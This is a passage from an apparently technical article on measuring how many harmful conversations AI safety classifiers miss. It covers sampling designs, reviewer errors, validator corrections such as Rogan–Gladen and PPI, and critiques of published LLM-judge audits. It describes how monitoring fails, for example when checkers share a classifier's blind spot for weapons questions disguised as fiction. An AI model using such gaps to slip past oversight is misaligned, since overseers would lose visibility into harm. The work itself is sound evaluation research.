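| Wider rule with a new exception | 73 | 5 | 1 | 15 |

Nearly 90% of the estimated misses come from one small stratum. The largest stratum contributes none, but that estimate is based on only 13 judgments. With 95% confidence, the miss rate there could be as high as about 21%, which would add around 1,200 misses and lower recall to about 50%. A single miss among the 13 would have lowered the recall estimate to 70%.

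Such a high rate may well be unlikely, because most edits that leave the exceptions alone have no obvious way to narrow a rule by adding one. But that argument comes from knowing how the program works, not from the sample. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran say that a single interval for recall would suggest more precision than their design supports, so they give an interval for each stratum instead. Their results list only the counts, but readers can calculate the intervals from them.

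### A simulation with news comments

Neyman allocation requires miss rates that the company doesn't know in advance. Wei and colleagues tested ways around this problem on the news comments and ten-keyword filter described earlier. Of the comments the filter let through, 4.1% were toxic. The goal was to estimate that rate to within 20% of its true value, which would place recall between about 29% and 38%. Since the comments were already labeled, the researchers could simulate checking a comment by revealing its label.

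The researchers trained a small language model on 100,000 comments and used it to score the rest. They then compared three ways of cutting the scores into strata. Equal-width bins divide the range from 0 to 1 into equal intervals. Quantile bins put the same number of comments in each stratum. The third method, a benchmark that nobody could use in practice, found a good set of cuts using the true labels. Quantile bins needed fewer checks than equal-width bins, and with enough bins they did nearly as well as the benchmark.

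The researchers also compared three ways of dividing the checks among the strata: equally, by Neyman allocation with the true rates, and by using a pilot. In a pilot, people check a fixed number of items in each stratum, estimate S from the results, and use those estimates to allocate the remaining checks. A stratum with no misses in the pilot would have an estimated S of zero and get no more checks. To prevent this, Wei and colleagues added one imaginary miss and one imaginary harmless comment to each stratum when calculating the allocation.

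The best combinations needed about half as many checks as random sampling, while the worst needed no fewer. The pilot method beat equal allocation. Adding strata always helped with Neyman allocation, but with the pilot method, adding more eventually wasted checks because each stratum needed its own pilot checks.

When the researchers used a stricter definition of toxicity, which made toxic comments rarer, larger pilots worked better. Adding strata gave worse results because each stratum then had too few checked comments to estimate its rate of toxic comments. At the lowest overall rate they tried, even the stratified samples contained tens of thousands of comments.

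The invented company would have the same trouble with a small pilot. Suppose reviewers checked 50 conversations in each group and found two misses among the high-scoring ones and none among the low-scoring ones, a typical result. With the imaginary results added, the low-scoring group's estimated miss rate would be 1.9%, when its actual rate is 0.05%. The group would therefore get about 1,867 of the 2,000 checks, and the standard error of the miss count would be about 820, which is smaller than with random sampling but larger than with equal allocation.

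As with Pinterest's risk scores, a poor second model makes the sampling less efficient but doesn't bias the estimate, so the company can use one that it wouldn't trust to moderate content. Ready-made tools exist for this kind of sampling, including an open-source one from Meta that Dobi and colleagues mention.

### Recall on Reddit

Wei and colleagues then applied the method to comments posted in six Reddit communities in December 2022, to find out what share of personal attacks the moderation had removed. For each community, they collected up to 100,000 comments, scored them with a model trained on attacks in a different community, and divided them into eight quantile bins. They labelled 50 comments per bin, or 400 per community.

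| Community | Attacks among visible comments | Random checks needed | Stratified checks needed | Saving | Recall (upper bound) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r/politics | 7.00% | 1,401 | 1,033 | 26% | 9.9% |
| r/AskReddit | 4.75% | 2,142 | 1,425 | 33% | 12.9% |
| r/wow | 4.25% | 2,455 | 2,078 | 15% | 15.0% |
| r/pcmasterrace | 4.00% | 2,567 | 1,488 | 42% | 18.2% |
| r/sex | 3.00% | 3,556 | 2,477 | 30% | 40.7% |
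| r/legaladvice | 1.50% | 7,591 | 5,027 | 33% | 83.6% |

The numbers of checks needed were calculated from the 400 labels, again for an estimate within 20% of the true rate. Stratification would require 15% to 42% fewer checks, even though the scoring model was trained on data from a different community.

The recall figures are upper bounds. The researchers knew roughly how many comments had been removed but not what most of them said, so they counted every removal as a correctly removed personal attack. This matters most for r/legaladvice, where moderators removed 7.65% of comments, many of them for being off topic. If only one removal in ten was a personal attack, recall there would be about 34% instead of 84%. The figures cover removals by both human moderators and software, so they don't measure any one classifier.

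The published confidence intervals look too narrow. For r/legaladvice, the 1.5% comes from 6 attacks in 400 comments, and the published 95% interval is 1.25% to 1.75%. That is within 17% of the estimate, but according to the same table, getting within 20% would take 5,027 stratified checks. An exact interval for 6 in 400 runs from about 0.6% to 3.2%, and stratification would not narrow it nearly enough to match the published one. With the exact interval's limits, the upper bound on recall could be anywhere from 70% to 93%. The comparison with r/politics would still hold, since 28 of its 400 comments were attacks and moderators there removed less than 1% of comments.

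### How many flagged items to check

Every check of a flagged item is one fewer check of an unflagged one. Shang and colleagues worked out the best split for measuring recall with a fixed total:

flagged checks / unflagged checks = √(odds that an unflagged item is harmful / odds that a flagged item is harmful)

The odds are p / (1 − p), where p is the share of that group that is harmful. The reasoning is the same as for Neyman allocation, except that the quantity being estimated is recall instead of a total.

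At the invented company, the odds are about 0.002 for unflagged conversations and 3.76 for flagged ones, so the best ratio is about 1 flagged conversation to 43 unflagged ones. Of 2,600 checks, only 59 would go to flags. The company actually checked 600. The table treats the flags as a simple random sample in both cases, which makes the standard error of precision slightly higher than the stratified audit's 1.6 points:

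| Flags checked | Unflagged checked | Standard error of recall | Standard error of precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 2,541 | 7.2 points | 5.3 points |
| 600 | 2,000 | 8.0 points | 1.7 points |

The company checked ten times as many flags as the formula recommends, which cut the uncertainty in its precision estimate to about a third and added less than a percentage point of uncertainty to its recall estimate. Shang and colleagues found the same pattern in their email data. As they shifted checks towards flagged emails, the interval for precision kept shrinking, while the interval for recall narrowed to a minimum and then widened slowly, most slowly for the rarest categories. They therefore recommend over-sampling flagged items in general, and using the formula when the exact trade-off matters.

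They also calculated how many emails Yahoo Mail would need to check to measure both precision and recall to within 5 percentage points. For a classifier with positives making up 1.8% of its unflagged emails, Yahoo Mail would need to check 307 flagged and 4,410 unflagged emails. For one with positives making up 21%, it would need to check only 141 flagged and 306 unflagged. The same calculation for the invented company gives about 465 flagged and 20,100 unflagged conversations.

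Like Neyman allocation, these formulas need a guess at the answer. Shang and colleagues take theirs from the test Yahoo ran before releasing each classifier. A company that audits every month can use the previous month's results, although a change in the mix of conversations would make that guess less accurate.

Webber also recommends checking mostly unretrieved items when recall is the priority, especially when recall is high. He warns that in small audits, extra checks narrow the recall interval less than expected under the usual rule that four times as many checks halve an interval's width. For recall, that rule holds only once the interval is well under 50 points wide.

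### Sampling that adapts

Importance sampling gives items unequal chances of selection and weights the results, as Pinterest does with its risk scores. Adaptive importance sampling updates those chances as labels come in, whereas a pilot uses early results only once, to plan the rest of the audit.

One such method is OASIS, which Marchant and Rubinstein introduced in *In Search of an Entity Resolution OASIS* (2017). They designed it for software that decides whether records in two databases refer to the same person or product. True matches can be as rare as one pair in several thousand, so evaluating this software is much like looking for a safety classifier's misses. OASIS works as follows:

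1. Group the pairs into strata by the software's similarity score.
2. Make an initial guess at the share of true matches in each stratum, based on the scores.
3. Calculate how often to sample each stratum so that the variance of the final estimate is as small as possible, given the current guesses.
4. Draw a pair, ask a person to label it and record its weight.
5. Update the guesses and return to step 3.

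If the guesses were wrong, step 3 could give some strata no chance of selection. OASIS therefore mixes in a small amount of purely random sampling, so that every pair can still be selected.

Marchant and Rubinstein compared OASIS with random sampling, stratified sampling in proportion to size, and importance sampling with fixed probabilities. They ran each method 1,000 times on six datasets to estimate the F1 score. OASIS needed up to 83% fewer labels for the same accuracy when there were over 3,000 non-matches for each match. It had no real advantage on a dataset with equal numbers of positives and negatives. Proportional stratification did little better than random sampling, much as in the invented example. Random sampling often produced no estimate until reviewers had labelled many pairs, because the F1 score is undefined until the sample contains a match or a predicted match.

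Fixed importance sampling did much better when the scores were calibrated, so that, for example, about 60% of pairs with a score of 0.6 were true matches. OASIS depended less on calibration because it could estimate the true match rates from the labels. This matters for safety classifiers because their scores may not be calibrated for unflagged conversations.

The pair's 2020 method extends the idea to many other measures, including recall alone and precision-recall curves, which plot precision against recall at every threshold. It also assumes that strata with similar scores have similar rates, so it uses labels from one stratum when estimating the rates in neighbouring ones. After 2,000 labels, its F1 estimates had the lowest error, or tied for the lowest, on six of seven datasets. With 5,000 labels on one dataset of product listings, its estimated precision-recall curves stayed close to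 the true one, while those from random sampling varied too much to be useful for choosing a threshold.

Another method, AdaStrat, adaptively chooses which points on the curve to measure, assuming that precision falls fairly steadily as the threshold drops. Sabharwal and Xue (2018), in *Adaptive Stratified Sampling for Precision-Recall Estimation*, report that it closely approximated the precision of a dataset of 3.5 million items by measuring 18 points, one-thirteenth as many as the best earlier approaches needed.

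Better sampling can reduce the error in a recall estimate only up to a point. Marchant and Rubinstein show that if every label were known in advance, sampling could in principle reduce the variance of an accuracy estimate to zero. For recall, even then, the standard error could not fall below about 2R(1 − R) / √n. With 2,600 checks at the invented company, that minimum is 0.6 points, far below the 8.0 of the actual audit. No real sampler would come close to the minimum, because that would require knowing where the misses were.

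Adaptive methods also require reviewers to label in rounds, with a recalculation after each, but some companies send out a whole batch at once. For this case, *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli, 2026) divides items into strata and gives items within each stratum unequal chances of selection. This method had lower error than either technique alone, even with rough scores and imperfect strata, but the gains can shrink if the selection chances are very poorly chosen.

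Another approach is to label outliers, the items with the most unusual scores. *Classifier performance estimation with unbalanced, partially labeled data* (2018) simulated settings where people normally investigate only items that score above a threshold. Labelling outliers gave better estimates of recall than labelling random items, and often did as well as an adaptive method. But outliers are not a random sample, so a company could not weight them by their chances of selection. It would have to model how scores are distributed among harmful and harmless items, and a wrong model could bias the estimate.

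When items have unequal chances of being checked, misses that the scores don't help to find can badly distort estimated recall. In their experiments with OASIS, Marchant and Rubinstein set the random part of the sampling to 0.1%. A pair in a stratum that seemed uninformative could therefore have as little as a thousandth of its chance under random sampling, and up to a thousand times the weight. In a sample of 2,000 of the invented company's unflagged conversations, a single miss could then count as 495,000, and estimated recall would fall to about 2%. Such a draw would be very rare, but audits without one would leave those misses out of the estimate and overstate recall. Raising the random part to 10% would cap the weight at 4,950, but a tenth of the checks would then go to conversations picked without regard to their scores.

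## What happens when the validator makes mistakes or is not independent?

Better sampling reduces the error from reading only part of the output, but it doesn't correct reviewers' wrong verdicts. The invented audit has so far assumed perfect reviewers, and its recall estimate depends heavily on that assumption.

### Small mistakes swamp rare harm

Suppose the invented company's reviewers wrongly call 0.5% of harmless conversations harmful. That would be a good error rate for reviewers who spend 30 seconds on each conversation. But there are 988,020 harmless unflagged conversations, so the audit's estimate would on average include about 4,940 false misses on top of the 1,980 real ones. Estimated recall would be 7,900 / (7,900 + 6,920), or 53%, when true recall is 80%. In the sample of 2,000, reviewers would report about 14 misses, about 10 of them wrongly.

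Estimated precision would hardly change. Only 2,100 flagged conversations are harmless, so if the validator wrongly confirmed 0.5% of them, it would add about 10 flags to the 7,900 counted as correct.

Overlooking harm also distorts estimated recall less than raising false alarms does. If reviewers overlooked 10% of the real misses, estimated recall would rise only to 82%. But harmless unflagged conversations outnumber harmful ones 499 to 1, so reviewers have far more chances to raise a false alarm than to overlook a miss. If they mislabeled 0.2% of the harmless conversations as harmful, the apparent number of misses would double. To keep the resulting error in recall below 3 percentage points, they could mislabel no more than about one harmless conversation in 2,600.

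A bigger sample would only narrow the confidence interval around the wrong estimate. With 48,000 checks, reviewers would report about 96 real misses and 240 false ones, and the 95% interval for recall would run from about 51% to 56%.

The company can remove most false misses by having a second person reread the 14 apparent misses, which takes little time. If the second reviewer's mistakes were independent of the first's, only about one false miss in 200 would remain after the second reading. In practice, more would remain, because a dark joke or a scene from a crime novel that misled one reader may well mislead another.

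### When the checker and the classifier share a blind spot

Now suppose that half of the 1,980 misses are weapons questions disguised as fiction, and that the reviewers don't recognize these either but judge everything else correctly. The audit would find two misses on average instead of four, and estimated recall would be 89%. If the reviewers recognized none of the misses, estimated recall would be 100%.

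The audit overstates recall because the reviewers make mistakes on the same conversations as the classifier. If they overlooked half of all harmful conversations, whether flagged or not, they would confirm 3,950 correct flags and 990 misses. Estimated recall would still be 80%, because both counts would be halved. The precision estimate would be badly wrong, at 39.5%, but the recall estimate would be more accurate than one from careful reviewers who shared the classifier's blind spot.

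Human checkers can miss the same cases as the classifier when both read the same incomplete text. Wang and Sang (2026), in *Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring*, studied coding models that can call software tools. They used a text-matching classifier to find attempted calls that the surrounding software had failed to register, then had people check its results. The stored outputs were cut off at 4,000 characters, so neither the classifier nor the checkers could see a call that came later. Ten of the 98 checked outputs reached the limit, all from the largest model.

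A shared rulebook can have the same effect. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) examined a language model that judged whether a food-ordering chatbot understood the customer's intent, kept to the brand's voice and personalized its replies. In 220 test conversations, the judge wrote 114 notes about problems with order confirmations or the contents of the cart. It had no category for these problems and filed 113 of the notes under brand voice. A person using the same three categories would have struggled to record the problems too.

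### What independence requires

"Independent" can mean several things. One is blind labelling, where the reviewer doesn't see the classifier's verdict. *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (Relins and Birks, 2026) describes a check that apparently was not blind. A language model read 2,977 British police logs for signs of problems such as homelessness. Reviewers then went through 250 passages and recorded whether they agreed with the model's label or would raise, lower or reject it.

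The review cut the estimated share of incidents with signs of substance misuse from 12.8% to 5.0%, and of homelessness from 9.7% to 2.9%. The homelessness estimate fell partly because the model had counted stays in hotels and hospitals as homelessness. But reviewers who see a label may defer to it, which could bias the corrected figures in either direction. The figures would be too high if reviewers accepted false positives, and too low if they accepted wrong "no evidence" labels.

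Organisational independence means that the checkers don't answer to the team that built the classifier. If that team chooses which conversations are checked, or reviewers can swap a confusing one for an easier one, the sample is no longer random and the sampling weights are wrong. The invented company can prevent this by having software draw the sample and by recording every conversation that reviewers fail to judge.

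The recall estimate depends most directly on whether the reviewers' errors are statistically independent of the classifier's. If they are, reviewers are no more likely to overlook a harmful conversation when the classifier missed it than when the classifier caught it, and their false alarms are similarly unrelated to the classifier's. Blind reviewers at an outside firm can still lack this independence if the company policy they follow is flawed, and a language model used as a checker can lack it if its training data overlaps with the classifier's. Some harmful conversations are also hard for both classifiers and reviewers to recognize, so fully independent errors are unlikely even in a well-run audit.

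The company could test for shared errors by asking specialists to reread random conversations from each stratum without a time limit. It would then compare how often the ordinary reviewers had overlooked harm in flagged and unflagged conversations. The comparison would need far more than four misses to be informative.

The estimate can be wrong even when reviewers' errors are independent of the classifier's. If reviewers wrongly label 0.5% of harmless conversations as harmful, the estimated recall is 53% whether or not their errors are independent.

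### Re-examining only the disagreements

Wang and Sang's checks show how a second review that seems sensible can favour the classifier. Their first annotator labelled the 98 outputs without seeing the classifier's verdicts and disagreed with it on 13. The researchers then reviewed only those 13 again, this time showing only the matched passage. Ten of the 13 labels changed, all in the classifier's favour.

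The agreement rate rose from 86.7% to 96.9%, and Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, rose from 0.713 to 0.936. This procedure could only increase agreement, because nobody rechecked the outputs on which the annotator and the classifier had agreed.

There were good reasons to change some labels. In 11 of the 13 cases, the tool call came after a block of code in a long output, and the annotator had stopped reading too early. In another, the annotator's copy had been cut off before the call. But Wang and Sang recognized that the selection was one-sided and ran a second check. A new annotator labelled the same outputs in full, without seeing any earlier labels. The researchers decided in advance that a third person would settle every case where the two annotators and the classifier did not all agree. The third person settled 15 cases and ruled against the classifier in six.

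| Reference labels | Classifier's precision | Kappa with classifier |
|---|---|---|
| First annotator | 70.0% | 0.713 |
| First annotator, after reopening 13 disagreements | 95.0% | 0.936 |
| Second annotator | 97.5% | 0.936 |
| Settled by the rule fixed in advance | 90.0% | 0.871 |

The final precision is much closer to 95% than to 70%, so most of the ten changes were probably right. But the first procedure would have made the classifier look better even if those changes had been wrong. The later rule is fairer but still leaves 83 unanimous outputs unexamined, so any error that all three shared would remain.

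The invented company would also be tempted to recheck only the conversations on which its reviewers and classifier disagree. Among the unflagged conversations in the sample, those are the four misses. If reviewers looked at these four again and withdrew two, estimated recall would rise from 80% to 89%, even though nobody had reread the other 1,996. A fairer second review would mix the apparent misses with a random selection of conversations that the first reviewers had cleared, without telling the second reviewers which were which. Any harm found in the random selection would need to be weighted to account for the cleared conversations that were not selected.

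### Reference labels depend on the standard

Reviewers who apply different policies can also produce different figures, even if each applies their policy perfectly. Yan (2026), in *When "Do Not" Is Not deny*, studied the instruction files that developers write for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Some security rules in these files match a built-in control that blocks an action or requires approval, while others depend on the model obeying them. A language model sorted 4,661 passages from 481 public files, and two security practitioners independently labelled 180 of the passages without seeing the model's answers.

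The model's precision was 89.4% when deciding whether a passage was a security rule, but only 35.0% when deciding whether a built-in control matched the rule. Both figures use the same reference labels, produced by settling the annotators' disagreements, so the gap comes from the different questions rather than different reviewers. The instruction to count uncertain cases as matches probably contributed to the gap.

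The standard for a match had a large effect on the main result, the share of security rules that a built-in control could enforce. The model's estimate was 16.6%. One annotator using a loose standard got 14.3%, and the agreed strict standard gave 4.4%. For example, a rule might allow `npm publish`, which releases a software package, only when cutting a release. A built-in control can block the command but can't detect whether a release is under way, so the rule has a match under the loose standard but not the strict one.

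A safety policy has similar boundaries. If the invented company narrowed its definition of harm so that a tenth of the harmful flags and half of the misses no longer counted as harmful, precision would fall from 79% to 71% and recall would rise from 80% to 88%, even though the classifier flagged the same conversations. Borderline cases may well be more common among the misses than the flags, so recall can be especially sensitive to the definition.

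In Yan's study, the model and both annotators also used the same table of Claude Code's controls. An error in the table could therefore have misled all three, and comparing the annotators' answers would not have revealed it. A later check against the official documentation found that the table described one setting backwards, omitted a feature and was imprecise about another. Yan looked for labels that these errors would have changed and found none.

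### What agreement between reviewers can show

In Yan's study, the two annotators agreed on whether a passage was a security rule 90.0% of the time, with a kappa of 0.77. When they disagreed, it was nearly always the second annotator who counted the passage as a rule. Careless mistakes would tend to go both ways, so this pattern suggests that the two had different ideas of what counts as a security rule.

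Some of this disagreement is genuine. Two competent reviewers can disagree about whether a bleak joke about suicide signals danger, and rereading it won't settle the question if the policy doesn't. A majority vote produces a single label but hides the split. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, a paper on certifying that language models are safe, suggest that future methods may need to treat the true label as something people estimate rather than observe. The company could also publish recall under both a broad and a narrow reading of its policy.

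Agreement statistics are hard to interpret when harm is rare. Kappa is calculated as:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two reviewers each read the 2,000 unflagged conversations. Both find the four real misses, and each wrongly labels ten others harmful, with no overlap between their mistakes. They agree on 1,980 of the 2,000, or 99.0%. If each had assigned the same number of harmful labels at random, they would be expected to agree on 98.6%, so kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is only 0.28. The high agreement rate mostly reflects how easy it is to agree that ordinary conversations are harmless. Either reviewer's labels alone would give a recall of 53%.

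Other statistics can hide the problem. Gwet's AC1, which is designed to be less sensitive to rare labels, would be 0.99 for these two reviewers. Positive agreement, which counts only harmful labels, would be (2 × 4) / (14 + 14), or 29%. This measure is more useful here because the recall estimate depends on those labels. Yan reported several measures for the question about matching controls, and all showed high agreement, with a kappa of 0.89, an AC1 of 0.95 and a positive agreement of 91%.

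Agreement can be low because reviewers saw different versions of the same output, rather than because they judged it differently. Wang and Sang's two annotators had a kappa of 0.736 overall, but 0.967 on the 62 outputs that both saw in identical form. Much of the apparent disagreement probably arose because the first annotator saw shortened copies of other outputs.

High agreement shows that people can apply a set of instructions consistently, but, as Yan points out, it doesn't prove that the instructions separate harmful from harmless content correctly. If both of the company's reviewers followed a policy that treated every fictional weapons question as harmless, they could agree perfectly and overlook the same classifier misses.

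### Correcting for a validator's error rates

Pinterest and Crayton's audits already use language models as checkers. A language model could check all 990,000 unflagged conversations, which would remove the sampling error but not the model's mistakes.

If the model's error rates are known, simple algebra can correct for them. Let p be the true share of harmful items and m the share that the model labels harmful. The model correctly labels some harmful items and wrongly labels some harmless ones, so:

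m = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

Here sensitivity and specificity describe the validator, not the safety classifier it is checking. Solving for p gives:

p = (m + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which dates from 1978. Suppose the company's validator has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.5%. Among the 10,000 flags, it would label as harmful about 7,110 harmful conversations and 10 harmless ones, so the uncorrected precision estimate would be 71.2%. The correction gives (0.712 − 0.005) / 0.895, or 79%, which matches the true precision.

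On the unflagged conversations, the same validator would recognize 1,782 of the 1,980 misses and wrongly condemn about 4,940 harmless conversations. The correction recovers the 1,980 exactly, but only if the company knows the validator's specificity almost perfectly:

| Specificity used in the formula | Estimated misses | Estimated recall |
|---|---|---|
| 99.3% | −233 | impossible |
| 99.4% | 875 | 90% |
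| 99.5% (true value) | 1,980 | 80% |
| 99.6% | 3,083 | 72% |

Using a specificity of 99.4% instead of 99.5% would leave the precision estimate at 79%. The change has a big effect on the recall estimate because most of the unflagged conversations that the validator labels harmful are false alarms, so the formula subtracts one large number from another to find a small difference. A specificity measured on 2,000 harmless conversations would have a standard error of about 0.16 percentage points, which is more than the gap between neighbouring rows.

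Published calibration sets can be much smaller. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge whether comments from different reviewers of a scientific paper were similar. In a calibration set of 164 pairs, the model recognized 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. Three errors in 94 are consistent with a false alarm rate of about 1% to 9%. That rate may be tolerable when similar pairs are common, but a validator with that rate would be useless for finding misses that occur at a rate of 0.2%. The study applied the correction to 65,704 pairs, including pairs of human comments, a type absent from the calibration set. It calls the assumption that the error rates carry over plausible but untested.

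The correction also needs a validator whose labels carry some information. Zhang and colleagues describe an automated check on their ordering chatbot that passed all 100 conversations in a batch where people confirmed 23 distinct defects. The check was set up to fail a conversation only when the software broke down or a fixed rule was violated, and it ignored the language model's quality scores. With a measured rate of zero, the formula can only give zero or an impossible value.

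### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, or PPI, corrects the validator's total directly instead of estimating its sensitivity and specificity. People check a random sample of the items that the model labelled, and the average difference between their labels and the model's becomes the correction:

estimated rate = model's rate on all items + average of (human label − model label) on the checked items

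Suppose people find 4 harmful conversations among the 2,000 unflagged ones, and the model labels 14 of them harmful. The model has overcounted by 10. Each checked conversation represents 495, so the estimated overcount across all unflagged conversations is 4,950. Subtracting that from the model's total of 6,722 leaves 1,772 misses, for a recall of 82%.

As with the risk scores used for sampling, a poor model makes the estimate noisier but not biased, as long as the people are right and the sample is random. PPI++ therefore adjusts how much the model's labels count:

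estimated rate = human rate + λ × (model's rate on all items − model's rate on the checked items)

Setting λ to 1 gives ordinary PPI, and setting it to 0 gives an estimate based only on the human labels. PPI++ uses the λ that should make the estimate vary least.

For the invented company's validator and 2,000 human checks, the standard large-sample formulas give:

| Method | Standard error of the miss count |
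|---|---|
| Human checks alone | about 990 |
| Rogan–Gladen | about 1,780 |
| PPI | about 1,590 |
| PPI++ | about 860 |

A model that labels 990,000 conversations with 99.5% specificity would therefore make the estimate worse under two of the three methods. The third, PPI++, would improve it slightly, lowering the standard error of recall from 8 percentage points to about 7. These figures are rough because the company would have to choose λ using only about four real misses.

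### How the two corrections compare

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that in large samples PPI is more precise than Rogan–Gladen unless the model is perfect. They also show that, for yes-or-no labels, PPI++ with the best λ is as precise as any standard method can be. They tested the methods on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two chatbots' answers. With human labels for 10% of the comparisons, the 90% intervals for a chatbot's win rate averaged 27 to 30 percentage points wide with PPI++, 35 to 44 with PPI, and 76 to 96 with Rogan–Gladen, which is so wide that it gives almost no information about which chatbot people prefer.

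Feng and colleagues found a similar pattern when testing whether a model's failure rate was below a safety limit. Their method estimates the judge's error rates from a small human-labelled set, and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* identifies the underlying estimator as Rogan–Gladen. PPI was usually better than this method at recognizing models that met the limit. A version of Feng and colleagues' test given the judge's exact error rates did better than both, so much of their method's weakness comes from estimating those rates. They warn that their approximations may not hold when failures are rare.

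Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) argue for Rogan–Gladen in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. Its advantage over PPI appears when harm is more common in the human-labelled set than in real traffic. Suppose the company had calibrated its validator on a benchmark in which half of the conversations were harmful. The validator would label 45.25% of them harmful, so PPI would add the shortfall of 4.75 percentage points to the validator's rate on real traffic. That would imply nearly 54,000 misses and a recall of about 13%. Rogan–Gladen would still give a recall of 80%, as long as the validator's sensitivity and specificity were the same on the benchmark as on unflagged conversations.

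That condition may well fail. The harmful conversations a safety classifier misses are probably harder to recognize than those in a benchmark, so the validator's sensitivity would be lower on them. PPI can avoid the problem if people check a random or correctly weighted sample of the unflagged conversations.

Lee and colleagues also examine when using a model is better than having the same people label a random sample. On Chatbot Arena, none of the seven model judges they tested beat human labels alone, even with the Rogan–Gladen correction, although one did on an easier benchmark. By their formula, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs both to be above about 85% to be worth using, even when half of the items are positive. At the invented company's miss rate of 0.2%, both would have to be about 99.8%.

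Comparisons between models are even more vulnerable to validator errors. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had language models grade two other models' answers to biology questions. One judge's sensitivity and specificity added up to 1.09 on the first model's answers and 1.38 on the second's, where a sum of 1 is no better than guessing. Correcting both models' scores with error rates measured on only one model's answers produced a confident estimate that the better model was worse.

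The invented company could make the same mistake when it replaces its classifier. The new classifier would leave a different set of conversations unflagged, and the validator might be better or worse at judging them. Fiedler recommends measuring the judge's error rates separately for each model before using the same correction for both. To do that, the company would have people check unflagged conversations from both classifiers.

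## What do published checks of AI safety classifiers show?

Researchers who use a language model as a safety judge often compare a sample of its verdicts with human labels and publish the results, usually including a recall, sensitivity or miss rate. The meaning of that figure depends on how they chose the sample, how many harmful items it contained and which denominator they used.

### A miss rate with the wrong denominator

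In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past*, Said and Sani (2025) tested whether a chatbot's safety depends on the language and tense of a request. They wrote 60 harmful requests based on threats in Nigeria, such as local fraud schemes and homemade guns. They put each request into four time frames, for example as a question about the past, in both English and Hausa. Three chatbots produced 1,440 answers, and another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, classified 933 (64.8%) as unsafe.

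Two safety experts then labelled 270 of the answers. Said and Sani call these a random sample in one place and a stratified random sample in another, but don't describe any strata or weights. They report that the judge agreed with the experts on 86.7% of the answers, with a precision of 94.4%, a false positive rate of 3.7% and a false negative rate of 9.6%. They take the false negative rate to mean that the judge misses one violation in ten.

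A false negative rate is normally the share of harmful items that the classifier missed. But the 26 unsafe answers that the judge missed are 9.6% of all 270 answers, including the safe ones. The agreement rate and the two error rates also add up to 100%, as they would if all three were shares of the same 270.

The published figures are enough to rebuild the full table. A rate of 3.7% gives 10 false flags, and a precision of 94.4% then implies about 168 correct ones:

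| | Experts: unsafe | Experts: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: unsafe | 168 | 10 | 178 |
| Judge: safe | 26 | 66 | 92 |
| Total | 194 | 76 | 270 |

By the usual definitions, the judge's miss rate is 26 / 194, or 13%, so its recall is 87%. It flagged 10 of the 76 answers that the experts considered safe, so its false positive rate is also 13%, though Said and Sani describe it as rarely too strict.

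If the sample was random, 87% is a sound estimate of the judge's recall on these 1,440 answers. The judge flagged 66% of the sampled answers and 65% of all answers, so there is no sign that flagged answers were over-represented. With 194 harmful answers in the sample, the 95% interval is about 81% to 91%. That is more harmful answers than most safety audits find, because every request was harmful and so were most of the answers.

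In the sample, the judge missed unsafe answers 16 more times than it wrongly flagged safe ones. Correcting for this raises the estimated share of unsafe answers from 64.8% to about 71%, which supports Said and Sani's view that their published rate is too low.

Their comparisons between languages are less reliable, because the published error rates combine English and Hausa. The judge labeled 44.6% of Claude 4.5 Opus's answers safe in Hausa and 37.1% in English. A miss rate about 12 percentage points higher in Hausa could by itself produce that gap.

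Said and Sani also checked whether the Gemini judge favoured Gemini's answers by having GPT-4o judge 150 of the answers. Both judges rated 40% of Claude's answers safe, but the Gemini judge rated 26% of Gemini 3 Pro's answers safe and GPT-4o rated 18% safe. Said and Sani attribute the difference to bias towards a related model. If the 150 answers were split evenly among the three chatbots, though, the difference is four answers.

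### High recall from six harmful answers

Recall is much harder to establish when the checkers find little harm. Afrasyab (2026), in *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting*, studied chatbots that answer medical questions too confidently. Four models each answered 300 questions under two prompts, and many of the questions lacked important information. One prompt asked only for a safe and accurate answer. The other told the model to list the missing evidence and avoid a definite diagnosis if it didn't have enough. The judge, GPT-5.4-nano, flagged 49.3% of answers to the first prompt as unsafe and 24.7% of answers to the second.

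Three physicians then reviewed 120 answers without seeing the judge's verdicts. The judge had flagged 44% of these answers, but a majority of the physicians considered only 6.7% unsafe. These figures imply that 8 of about 53 flags were right, a precision of 15%. If 15% of the flags were right for both prompts, the new prompt lowered the true rate of unsafe answers from about 7% to 4%, not from 49% to 25%. Precision may differ between the prompts, and Afrasyab warns against applying the 15% to the whole study.

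A second set of 90 answers concentrated on those that GPT-5.4-nano labeled unsafe and a second judge, Claude Sonnet 5, labeled safe. Afrasyab discarded one physician's labels for this set. That physician had labeled 87.8% of the answers unsafe, compared with 5.8% of the first set, and had given nearly identical reasons for 79 of the 90. The exclusion probably changed few of the majority verdicts, because the other two physicians agreed on 97.1% of the answers they could judge. They agreed with Sonnet's labels on all 46 disputed answers they could judge.

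The analysis also left out 21 of the 90 answers, mostly because the text was cut off. A disproportionate share of these were answers that both judges had called unsafe, which were probably the most likely to be truly unsafe. Leaving them out could therefore make the first judge's precision look worse than it was. It also removed some of the cases most useful for measuring recall.

The right label for a cut-off answer is unclear. The missing part might have contained a warning that made the answer safe, but a patient who received only the first part wouldn't have seen it. Researchers can decide in advance which version to judge, or report results twice, counting all cut-off answers first as safe and then as unsafe. This choice doesn't affect the verdict on the 46 disputed answers, so it doesn't weaken the evidence that the judge flags too much.

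Because the first two sets contained so few unsafe answers, Afrasyab put together a third set of 72. It included many questions with missing information and answers to a prompt that ordered the model to commit to a diagnosis. The physicians could judge 66 of these answers:

| | Physicians: unsafe | Physicians: safe |
|---|---|---|
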